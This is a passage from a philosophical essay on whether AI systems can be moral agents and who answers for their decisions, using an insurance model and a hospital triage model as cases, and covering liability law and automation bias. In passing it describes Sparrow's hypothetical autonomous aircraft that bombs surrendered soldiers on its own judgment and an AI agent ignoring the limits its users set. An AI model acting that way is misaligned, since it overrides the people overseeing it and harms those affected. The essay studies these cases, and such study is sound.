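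Premise 3 can still hold despite all this, because Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility. On their account, a moral agent is a source of good or harm but need not be responsible for either. They would also count animals and organisations as moral agents. Brey (2014) keeps much of this idea but calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors" instead. The insurer could use either term to record which of its systems do harm, but neither gives the woman a reason to blame Cora.

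### Companies as artificial agents

A more ambitious case for AI agency begins with an analogy to organisations. The philosopher Christian List observes in the abstract of a talk, *Do Group Agents Have Free Will?* (2024), that people commonly treat companies, courts and states as responsible over and above their individual members. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's description of a workshop on the analogy, notes that group agency is already a sort of artificial agency because people create and shape these bodies.

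In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting to show how a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Suppose a panel of three votes on an insurance claim, and the insurer covers a treatment only if it was medically necessary and the policy was in force.

| | Necessary? | Policy in force? | Cover the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
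| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each question and then applies the insurer's rule, it covers the treatment, even though two of its three members would refuse. An insurer that wants to give consistent reasons for its decisions has to do something like this, so its judgment can differ from what most of its staff think.

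List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the options and judge them morally, and has enough control to choose between them. They do not require the group to have feelings of its own, so if they are right, an AI system might also meet these conditions without feeling anything.

However, the panel's members supply the understanding, as a hospital's staff do. As far as anyone knows, no part of an AI system understands what it is like to be injured and short of money. So the comparison makes it plausible that a moral agent need not be a single conscious mind, but it gives much less support to the idea that one could exist without any conscious mind in it.

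*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's work, reports that he would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers made it moral or an agreement settled in advance who would be liable. It objects that requiring designers to build moral AI is too demanding, because doing so is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

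### Derived intentions and sampled outputs

Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that a computer's purposes come from people. Designers determine how it will respond, and users start it. She accepts that computers are not morally neutral, since they put those purposes into effect, but denies that they have the mental states needed to form an intention to act.

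Keshet extends this kind of argument to language models. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about a dog *for the thinker*, who is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet calls this intrinsic aboutness. A thermometer reading has only derived aboutness, because only the people who read it take the number to be about the temperature. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is therefore malfunctioning but not mistaken. Keshet argues that responsibility requires commitments, that commitments require both intrinsic aboutness and the capacity to take an act as one's own, and that language models have neither.

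Keshet's title refers to the way a model picks its words. Suppose a model must answer "approve" or "deny" and computes a raw score for each, *a* and *d*. The software turns the scores into a probability of denial:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(d − a)/T))

The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If "deny" scores one point higher than "approve", the model denies the claim 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the denial rate approaches 100%. An engineer can change these rates by adjusting *T*, without affecting how the model assessed the claim.

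Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice in any sense that matters for responsibility. But this does not settle whether the model weighed the case when it produced the scores, since a person can weigh a hard case carefully and then toss a coin. To show that the model did not, Keshet has to rely on the claim that it works entirely by statistical patterns, with no grasp of reasons as reasons.

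That claim rests partly on a description of training in which a model only learns to predict human text and never samples its own outputs. Many current models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which they produce their own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This weakens an argument that relies on how the models learned, though it does not prove that they understand anything.

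Keshet considers four objections. One comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system may count as having beliefs if treating it that way helps to predict what it does. Keshet replies that useful predictions do not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. A functionalist, who thinks a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, could object that a model's states might play that role. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs is not enough. That is true, but it does not answer the many functionalists who also care about a system's internal organisation.

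The third objection is that free will requires only responsiveness to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that models respond to reasons. The fourth objection is that models already produce good moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. A user can test this by pasting both answers into one conversation and asking the model to reconcile them.

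Testing whether anything means something to a model is harder. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) reviews attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity and finds them unpromising. Probes that seem to detect what a model takes to be true can fail on the same sentences with "not" added.

The outside origin of an AI system's values cannot matter in itself, because people also get some of their values from parents and teachers. Formosa and colleagues compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. This comparison better identifies the problem as the inability to revise values. Someone raised in a cult can sometimes come to question it, and the values they then keep are more clearly their own.

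### Feeling and acting for the right reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be accountable, mainly because they cannot feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks a zombie would lack the understanding that responsibility requires, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt any. Véliz also argues that giving an algorithm a list of values with numerical weights does not make it value anything, and that it cannot act for moral reasons if it cannot value.

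One objection is that people understand many harms they have never suffered. A doctor who has never been depressed can learn from her patients how bad depression is. Véliz can reply that the doctor draws on other bad experiences of her own. A better test is a "Vulcan", a creature that is conscious but feels no pleasure or pain, which Formosa and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Suppose a Vulcan judge jails an innocent man because she could not be bothered to read the file. She knows from testimony that prison ruins lives, and she knows that she had a duty to read it. Many people would blame her, and if they are right, a moral agent does not need to feel pleasure or pain. But she is still conscious, so the example does not show that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent.

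In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma (2009) argues that praise and punishment are rational only towards beings that can consciously experience states like pride and shame. This seems right about blame meant to make someone sorry. Other kinds of blame have less to do with the wrongdoer's feelings, as when a victim wants an official finding that what happened to her was wrong, though even then she usually wants the finding to be against someone.

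In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) focus on the act itself. They imagine a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but something is wrong with what he does because he acts out of hatred. A machine could similarly do everything right, but not for the right reasons.

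The soldier has bad reasons, though, whereas on this view the machine has none, and lacking good reasons seems less objectionable than hatred. A patient might reasonably prefer an indifferent machine to a doctor who despises her. Their argument is still a reason to deny that the machine is a moral agent, since a being that cannot act for reasons at all cannot act for moral ones, but it is less clearly a reason not to use the machine.

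Critics who follow Aristotle go further and require a moral agent to be virtuous. A virtuous person does the right thing with the right feelings and for the right reasons, and has learned from long experience of living to see what a situation requires. They argue that training can at most make a machine behave as such a person would. They may be right about virtue, but moral agency cannot require it, because cruel and careless people can be blamed for what they do, and only moral agents can be blamed.

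### Limited moral agency

Formosa and colleagues allow for intermediate cases. They use the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical agent and illustrate them with toasters. The lowest kind merely affects people, as a toaster does when it burns someone's hand. At the next level, the toaster's designers have built in some protection, such as a light that warns when the metal is hot. An *explicit* ethical agent would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. A *full* ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will.

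A toaster that reasoned about its light would still be too limited to count as a moral agent. But they suggest that a future system might count, in a limited way, even without being conscious, if it could identify the moral considerations in many kinds of new situations, weigh them and act on the result. One way to build it would be to combine learning from examples with explicit moral principles. They are exploring this possibility and do not claim to have shown that moral agency does not require consciousness.

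Current language models already do some of what Formosa and colleagues describe, at least on the surface. They can list the considerations in an unfamiliar dilemma and reach a verdict. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether this is deliberation or an imitation of it, and better performance alone may not answer that question.

Their proposal has an odd consequence for accountability. They think that only a conscious being can be a *moral patient*, one that others can wrong. A limited moral agent without consciousness would then have duties to others, although nobody would have duties to it. People could criticise its decisions and perhaps get better ones, but no sanction could be bad for it. So it might be answerable in a thin sense without being accountable, and premise 2a is about accountability.

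### A child, a psychopath, a company and a language model

People and their institutions also meet the five conditions unevenly. The last row below describes a language model that gives good moral reasons for a verdict it would reverse if someone reworded the case.

| | Control | Moral reasons | Understanding | Feeling | Affected by blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old child | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
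| Psychopath | Yes | Selectively | Knows the rules, may not grasp the wrong | Yes, with little guilt | By penalties more than reproach |
| Company | Yes | Through its staff | Through its staff | Only its staff | Through its money and staff |
| Language model | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Unknown | Its text changes |

A small child has feelings and minds being told off, but few people would hold her fully responsible for pushing her brother off a swing. So feeling and sensitivity to blame are not enough for full responsibility. Tollon follows Strawson in saying that adults take an "objective attitude" to small children, punishing them to teach them, not because they deserve it. An engineer who retrains a model does something similar. But parents also explain why pushing people is wrong, and they expect the child to see this for herself one day.

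Psychopaths raise a different problem, since most of them know what the rules are. Tollon agrees with Shoemaker that they are not accountable, because they cannot appreciate from the victim's point of view why what they did was wrong. Others can still think badly of their characters and ask for their reasons. Criminal courts usually disagree about accountability, and normally convict a psychopath who knew that an act was illegal. Accountability needs less moral understanding than Tollon thinks if the courts are right. But if Tollon is right, being able to feel pain does not guarantee the understanding that Véliz requires, though it may still be necessary for it.

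The company shows that a responsible agent may not need feelings of its own. But Cora is not in the same position, because working among moral agents does not make it one. If the insurer's staff understand and correct Cora's decisions, that is a reason to hold the insurer responsible.

Suppose a language model recommends rejecting a health insurance appeal, citing fairness to other policyholders. When a clerk rewrites the same appeal in the third person, the model recommends accepting it, citing medical need. Both sets of reasons are thoughtful, and a human reviewer could reasonably have given either. But since only the wording changed, the stated reasons do not fully explain why the recommendations differ. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the more general problem that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable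 standpoint of its own.

In 2022, Tollon denied that AI systems are answerable, arguing that they could offer only technical explanations of their behaviour. A language model will now give reasons in plain English for almost anything, but this isn't enough to make it answerable, since it may only be generating a defence to suit each verdict.

People also make up reasons after the fact. If a human reviewer had made both rulings, her manager could show them to her side by side, and she would have to say which was wrong. Someone can show the model both rulings too, and it may well pick out the wrong one and explain the mistake. This counts in its favour only if it also rejects bad criticism, because a model that accepts any objection is responding to pressure.

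### Evidence and definition

Fleig-Goldstein thinks behaviour can show whether an AI system is accountable. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he distinguishes a commitment to a norm from a habit of obeying it. Someone committed to honesty may still lie, but she is prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism, and to try to do better. A system that obeys a norm without commitment deserves no praise, and is merely incompetent if it breaks the norm.

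He proposes detecting commitments by testing for what he calls *meta-reflection*. A system has this capacity towards an aim if it adapts how it thinks when its own limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as those limits allow. For example, an insurer might cut the amount of text its model can read from forty pages to four. A model with a strong commitment to accurate decisions would look for the pages that settle the claim, while one with a weaker commitment would read the first four and guess.

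This would be useful to know about any system, but it is less clear that it reveals a *moral* commitment. A con artist who has ten minutes with a victim instead of an hour may adapt well without thinking that he ought to cheat people. Fleig-Goldstein himself says that being disposed to do something, or even to acquire such a disposition, falls short of thinking that one should do it, and his test seems open to the same worry.

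*Asymmetric Communication* rejects the search for behavioural tests. It argues that making a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences when they stop trusting your word. Because this is a standing rather than an ability, no test of a model on its own could reveal it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a place.

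The dispute is less a matter of definition than that suggests, because people do not grant this standing arbitrarily. Parents give a child more of it as she learns to keep promises and explain herself, and giving it to a thermostat would be pointless. If standing depends partly on abilities, evidence about those abilities is still relevant to the dispute.

Researchers can gather some of that evidence by measuring whether a model ignores irrelevant wording, whether it yields only to good criticism, and whether a correction lasts beyond the conversation. Favorable results could bring a system closer to counting as answerable, but they would not settle the disagreement with Floridi and Sanders, who use "moral agent" for something that need not be responsible.

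Consciousness is harder to deal with because it raises both sorts of question. Whether a model feels anything is presumably a matter of fact, but there is no agreed way to find out. No experiment on the model could show whether responsibility requires feeling, and people who agree on all the facts about the Vulcan judge still disagree about whether she is responsible.

So present systems probably lack moral agency, as premise 3 says, if moral agency means what accountability requires. They still respond to reasons inconsistently, and nobody has shown that anything matters to them. Even if this conclusion is too confident, the woman whose claim Cora denied needs someone she can hold to account now, and she should not have to win an argument about machine consciousness before she can complain.

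## Who is responsible when an AI system decides

According to premise 4, when a current AI system makes a decision, no person is responsible in its place. That looks false in Cora's case, because an insurer that lets software deny claims should check that the software can read dates. The premise is more plausible when everyone involved seems to have done their job.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients can go home. The model reads the notes and vital signs, and a nurse confirms its recommendation. In a trial, 5 of every 10,000 patients sent home on its recommendation died within a week from a condition the hospital could have treated, compared with 8 when nurses decided alone. The hospital sends home 40,000 patients a year, so its managers expect about 20 such deaths a year instead of 32.

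One evening the model recommends sending home a 58-year-old man with back pain. The receptionist had typed in his notes that the pain was sudden and felt like tearing, which would probably have made an experienced nurse suspect a torn aorta. But the hospital tells nurses to open the notes only if a patient looks unwell, and he looks comfortable. He goes home and dies that night. There are 19 such deaths that year, so the model has stayed within its tested error rate. His daughter wants to know who is responsible.

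### Knowledge and control

The idea that learning machines create a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If a candle burns down a house, that is the fault of whoever lit it, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.
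3. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody can look inside it and read what it has learned. If it keeps learning in use, its surroundings shape its behaviour too.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
5. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, and wants morality and the law to adapt.

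The triage model stopped learning before the hospital bought it, but nobody could have predicted that it would misjudge this man, although the managers knew that about 20 people a year would die. Matthias replies to this kind of point in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how often lifts work well is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible.

This seems wrong, because knowing about a risk is often enough for blame. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd does not know whom the bullet will hit, but is still responsible if it kills someone. Step 1 is too strong if its "relevant facts" include the victim's identity.

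The managers also had some control. Suppose the model has a more cautious setting that would keep another 6,000 patients a year in the department and cut deaths among those sent home to 3 in 10,000. With 34,000 people going home, about 10 would die instead of 20. The managers chose the looser setting because the department had no room. That may have been the right choice, since people also die in overcrowded emergency departments, but the managers knew the figures when they made it.

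### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a process of elimination to reach a conclusion like Matthias's. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take a lot of resources, and asks who should stand trial.

1. War can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them like vermin.
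2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. If it also learns and chooses for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because her orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished.
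5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Step 3 is the most important one for the hospital. Armies usually say that an officer who sends in a weapon accepts the risk that it will go astray, as she does when she fires artillery. Sparrow agrees if the weapon is merely unpredictable, but he thinks the comparison with artillery fails if the weapon really makes its own choices, based on its own ends.

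The triage model is much more like an artillery shell. It scored a patient wrongly, but it had no aim that competed with the hospital's. So on Sparrow's own reasoning, the hospital accepted the risk of such errors when it started using the model.

This creates a tension between premises 3 and 4. The more a critic insists that AI systems are mere mechanisms, the harder it is to explain how a system's decision could relieve its users of responsibility. Sparrow answers that there is a middle zone between mere mechanisms and responsible agents. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them. An AI agent that ignores the limits its users set may come close to that zone, but a model that returns a risk category does not.

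### The desire to punish

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when something causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more and more of this harm, so people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve it, and their makers deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, which is often not the case. This leaves what Danaher calls a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

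Danaher does not argue against using robots. He also separates this gap from the lack of anyone to pay compensation, a problem he thinks the law can fix.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested his claim about people's reactions by giving participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's bombing example. They were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans. The participants did find something to blame, but if present systems are not moral agents, part of that blame was misplaced. To avoid awkward questions, a hospital could take advantage of this tendency by saying that the algorithm missed the diagnosis.

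*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to discredit the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. Even if the argument succeeds, it may not make the man's daughter less angry. She could easily direct her anger at the nurse, who was the person closest to the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this situation a moral crumple zone.

### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the lack of anyone to blame as only one of at least four problems. The last column of this table applies each problem to the triage case, with some details added.

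| Gap | What is missing | Example | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for the harm | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted | Developer, managers and nurse each have an excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The nurse cannot say why the model rated the man low-risk |
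| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain themselves to citizens | US states whose contractors could not or would not explain failures in welfare software | The developer keeps the model's workings secret, so a public hospital cannot explain them |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | A technology manager who sincerely thinks that limiting her products' harms is not her job | Managers track waiting times but not deaths at home |

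Machine learning is only one cause of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point to secretive contractors and the number of people involved, and note that a large bureaucracy can produce a culpability gap without any AI.

The hospital can do something about the last three gaps. It can buy from a developer that will let outsiders examine the model, and it can put a named manager in charge of following up patients who go home. After either step, there might still be no one to blame. Da Silva (2024) similarly says in *Responsibility Gaps* that explainable AI could improve public accountability and still leave the culpability gap open.

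### Responsibility for taking the risk

Some apparent responsibility gaps are cases where it is hard to find out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The chapter concludes that several people were responsible, although it is very difficult to say how responsible each one was.

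Da Silva reports that Philip Pettit uses the same ferry as an example of a gap, because the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Both views could be right, since several people may each have been somewhat to blame while their shares together still seem too small for nearly 200 deaths. For Da Silva, a gap is this kind of mismatch between how much responsibility there seems to be and how much anyone can bear.

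Da Silva also describes a more exact test from Johannes Himmelreich (2019). An outcome *x* involves a gap if and only if:

1. something that is only minimally an agent does *x*;
2. nobody is responsible for *x*; and
3. a human who did *x* would be responsible for it.

The first condition excludes harms caused by things that aren't agents, such as storms. The third excludes errors that would not have been anyone's fault if a person had made them. If the man had shown no sign of a torn aorta, a careful nurse could also have sent him home, so there would be no responsibility gap when a model did the same. But the notes mentioned tearing pain, and a nurse who read them and still sent him home would have been at fault, so the third condition is met. If we grant that the model is a minimal agent, whether there is a gap depends on the second condition.

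According to Da Silva, Himmelreich and others think that responsibility gaps usually disappear once the case is described properly. If we describe the event as "the model misjudges this man", nobody had much control over it. But the managers had plenty of control over whether to run a system that would send about 20 people a year home to die, under a rule that kept nurses away from the notes. Peter Königs (2022) makes a related argument that gaps are a "philosophical mirage" because harm from AI systems comes from reckless or malicious developers and users.

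This argument is convincing about responsibility, but less so about blame. The managers knowingly took a risk, so they must be able to defend it. They have a good defence, since they expected twelve fewer deaths a year. If that defence succeeds, they are answerable for running the model but not blameworthy. Daniel Tigard uses this distinction. In Da Silva's summary, he thinks that when nobody is accountable, other practices, such as giving reasons, can sometimes be enough.

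The managers' defence of the model does not cover their rule about the notes. If reading each patient's notes takes a minute, 40,000 patients take about 670 hours a year, well under half of one nurse's working time. Matthias dismisses the idea that an expert should check every result, because he has in mind places with no expert available, but at this hospital a nurse was standing next to the patient. Unless the managers had evidence that reading the notes would not help, they were careless, and what looked like a responsibility gap was an ordinary management failure.

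There could still be a case in which nobody was careless. Suppose the trial had shown that nurses who read the notes overrode the model so badly that more patients died, and the managers made the rule for that reason. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame for the man's death, even though a nurse who made the same mistake would have. This gap is real but much narrower than premise 4 suggests.

### Whether a gap would be bad

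Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some gaps of this kind. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain this view, a bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is culpable. The same can hold for AI if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. The hospital might not pass this test, because the cautious setting was feasible. It might also fail if most of the missed patients spoke little English and so had poorer notes, because their risk could then be higher even though the average was lower.

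Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable precautions with AI. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to develop standards of care rather than to think that responsibility gaps are bad in themselves.

Königs also asks what would be so bad about a gap. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, helps answer this by listing the benefits philosophers attribute to blame. They think it deters bad behaviour, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, and lets victims protest and demand acknowledgement. Gogoshin also reports Königs's reply to Danaher's worry about retribution, which is that purely forward-looking sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice. For example, a regulator could fine the hospital for not reporting deaths, without claiming that anyone deserved to suffer for this death.

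If nobody was at fault, the daughter does not seem to lose much by having nobody to blame. The hospital can still investigate and tell her what happened. She has nobody to resent, but neither does someone whose father dies in an operation that the surgeon performed well.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more serious danger, which is that people may take less care when they do not expect to be held responsible. The managers might have thought harder about their rule if they had not expected "the model was within its error rate" to end the discussion. This danger justifies making the hospital prove that it took every precaution, but it does not justify blaming people who did.

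In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some gaps are welcome. Da Silva summarises the argument, which concerns tragic choices, where even the right act does serious harm. People can deny that such choices exist, bear the cost of making them, or delegate them. Delegating to a machine is sometimes best, in Danaher's view, partly because the machine feels no anguish. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a model could choose between them and spare a doctor from having to live with the decision. (Susienka would presumably object that respect for the losing patient requires somebody to bear that weight.)

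Sending the man with back pain home was a mistake, though, not a tragic choice, because he needed a scan. The choice between the two settings was more tragic, since one meant 10 deaths at home and the other meant 6,000 more people in a crowded department. But the managers made that choice themselves, so nobody can use Danaher's argument to excuse them from explaining it.

### Taking responsibility in advance or afterwards

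One could ask someone to take responsibility instead of searching for someone who already has it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person accept responsibility for whatever the machines do in exchange for the prestige of an office. In the hospital, the medical director could sign such an agreement before the model treats its first patient.

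Maximilian Kiener (2022) raises a dilemma for this sort of proposal, which Da Silva discusses. If the director did nothing wrong, blaming her is inappropriate even if she signed the agreement. If she did something wrong, people can blame her without the agreement, so in neither case does the agreement make her deserve blame.

Kiener suggests that people can take responsibility after the harm as well as before it, by making themselves answerable. This is more promising, because people can take on a duty to explain but cannot take on guilt in the same way. They can take on this duty much as they would by making a promise. If the director tells the daughter "I will find out why this happened and come back to you", she owes the daughter an explanation that she may not have owed before.

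The weakness is that perhaps nobody will volunteer to answer for the model. A hospital could fix this by making it part of the director's job. That would be fair even if she were blameless, since explaining a death is much less of a burden than being punished for it. Da Silva doubts that someone in charge can really apologise for conduct they had no part in. That would be a problem if a new director took over the week after the man died, though she could still investigate the death and explain it.

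### What the developer, the hospital and the nurse owe

The developer owed the hospital honest error figures, including which illnesses the model tends to miss. After the death, it should find out whether the model generally gives too little weight to what receptionists type, and warn other hospitals if so. It would be to blame if it knew about this weakness and said nothing, but not merely because the model made an error of a kind the developer had disclosed.

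The hospital owes the most, because it decided to use the model, chose the setting and wrote the rule about the notes. It must be able to defend each choice to the daughter. If it lacked good evidence for the rule, it also owes her an admission of fault and future patients a better rule.

The nurse owed the man her attention, and she gave him as much as her instructions allowed. She is probably not to blame, though she would be if she had seen him wince and ignored it. She may still feel terrible, like the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be decent of her to tell the daughter how sorry she is, and the hospital should not treat that as a confession.

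This suggests a weaker version of premise 4:

*4a. When a present AI system decides, people are usually answerable for using it, but sometimes nobody deserves blame for a particular harm.*

Premise 4a is compatible with delegation, but it gives critics a reason to demand that someone be answerable before a system starts making decisions, and that there be a way to compensate the people it harms.

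### Compensation without blame

Moral blame implies wrongdoing, whereas legal liability can simply be a rule about who pays. Danaher thinks strict liability, vicarious liability and insurance funds could ensure that people harmed by robots are compensated. Da Silva adds, correctly, that making someone pay who is not really responsible does not close the gap in moral responsibility, though victims and their families may still need the money.

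Most claims for medical harm rest on negligence, so a claimant has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. A claim against the hospital would probably succeed if its rule about the notes was careless. It is harder to say what happens in the version where nobody was careless.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A patient wronged by a nurse can therefore claim from the hospital instead of relying on the nurse's savings. But the rule applies only if a member of staff has committed a wrong. If the nurse acted reasonably and the law does not count the AI model as a member of staff, the hospital is not vicariously liable.

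*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. The strict form requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The developer will say that the model performed as documented, since it sent home only about as many dying patients as the trial predicted. The family could reply that failing to react to "tearing" pain is a defect even if the overall error rate matched the prediction. The family's argument seems stronger to me if other models catch such cases, but a court could rule for either side.

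Under *strict liability* in its purest form, whoever runs an activity pays for the harm it does, even if there was no carelessness or defect. Da Silva reports that List would fall back on this rule when an AI system cannot be responsible itself. The rule would cover the man's death even if everyone had behaved perfectly, so it is the only one of these rules that clearly closes the compensation gap.

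The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so a claim against the hospital itself would depend mainly on national law.

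The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI, and courts decide most cases under state law. Hospitals are normally liable for their employees' negligence. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

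A no-fault fund is another possibility. The United States has one for vaccines. A tax on each dose funds it, and it pays for certain rare injuries even when the vaccine had no defect. A similar fund for the triage model could pay $500,000 for each of 20 deaths a year, at a cost of $250 for every patient who goes home.

But it would be odd to compensate families only for deaths that followed the model's advice. When nurses decided alone, 32 people a year died in the same way, and their families got nothing unless they could prove negligence. If the hospital had to pay for every death that followed the model's advice but only for careless mistakes by nurses, it could save money by letting nurses decide alone again, and about twelve more people a year would die.

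## How far people defer to machine advice

The nurse who confirmed the triage model's recommendation had little chance of catching its mistake, because the hospital had told her not to open the notes. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that approvers defer to a system even when they can see the evidence against it. If that is right, letting her read the notes might not have saved the man.

To defer to a machine is to let its output replace or shift one's own judgment, and this is often sensible. A driver in a strange city relies justifiably on her navigation app, because it usually knows the roads better than she does. If she follows it past a sign saying that the bridge is closed, she shows automation bias. (Some drivers have followed their navigation systems into rivers, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.)

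*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of *commission* when they follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission* when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Suppose software marks suspicious insurance claims in red. A clerk makes an error of commission if he refuses a red claim as undocumented when the receipt is in the file. He makes an error of omission if he pays a claim with an obviously forged receipt because it is not red.

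Errors of omission are easier to overlook, because there is no bad advice on record. The Straits Times column also mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, presumably because they were waiting for the car to brake.

### Measuring deference

When a decision is a number, researchers often measure deference by the *weight of advice*:

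weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a claims reviewer thinks that an injured woman needs 12 sessions of physiotherapy. A model suggests 6, and the reviewer settles on 8. The weight is (8 − 12)/(6 − 12), or about 0.67, so he moved two thirds of the way towards the advice. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

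The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model had suggested 11 and the reviewer had then changed his estimate to 9 for some other reason, the weight would be 3. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excluded cases with a small gap and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The resulting weights were 0.41 for a personal AI adviser and 0.44 for a human expert.

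Whether 0.67 is too much depends on who is more accurate. If the reviewer and the model make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_m²)

where σ_h is the typical size of the reviewer's errors and σ_m that of the model's. If these are 4 sessions and 2 sessions, *w* is 16/20, or 0.8, and the reviewer deferred too little. But suppose he knew that the woman had just had a second operation, which the model's data did not include. Then he should have given this piece of advice much less weight, however good the model's record, and 0.67 looks like automation bias.

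For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people follow the machine, but a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they defer too much. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two approvers each accept 90. The first rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones, so no errors remain. The second rejects 10 at random. On average she catches one wrong recommendation and rejects nine right ones, which leaves 18 errors, compared with 10 if she had accepted everything. Both have the same rate of agreement, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to know which recommendations were wrong, and preferably also what people would have decided without advice.

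### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026) met both requirements in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 359 people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

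People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could consult a chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on only about half of the questions, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

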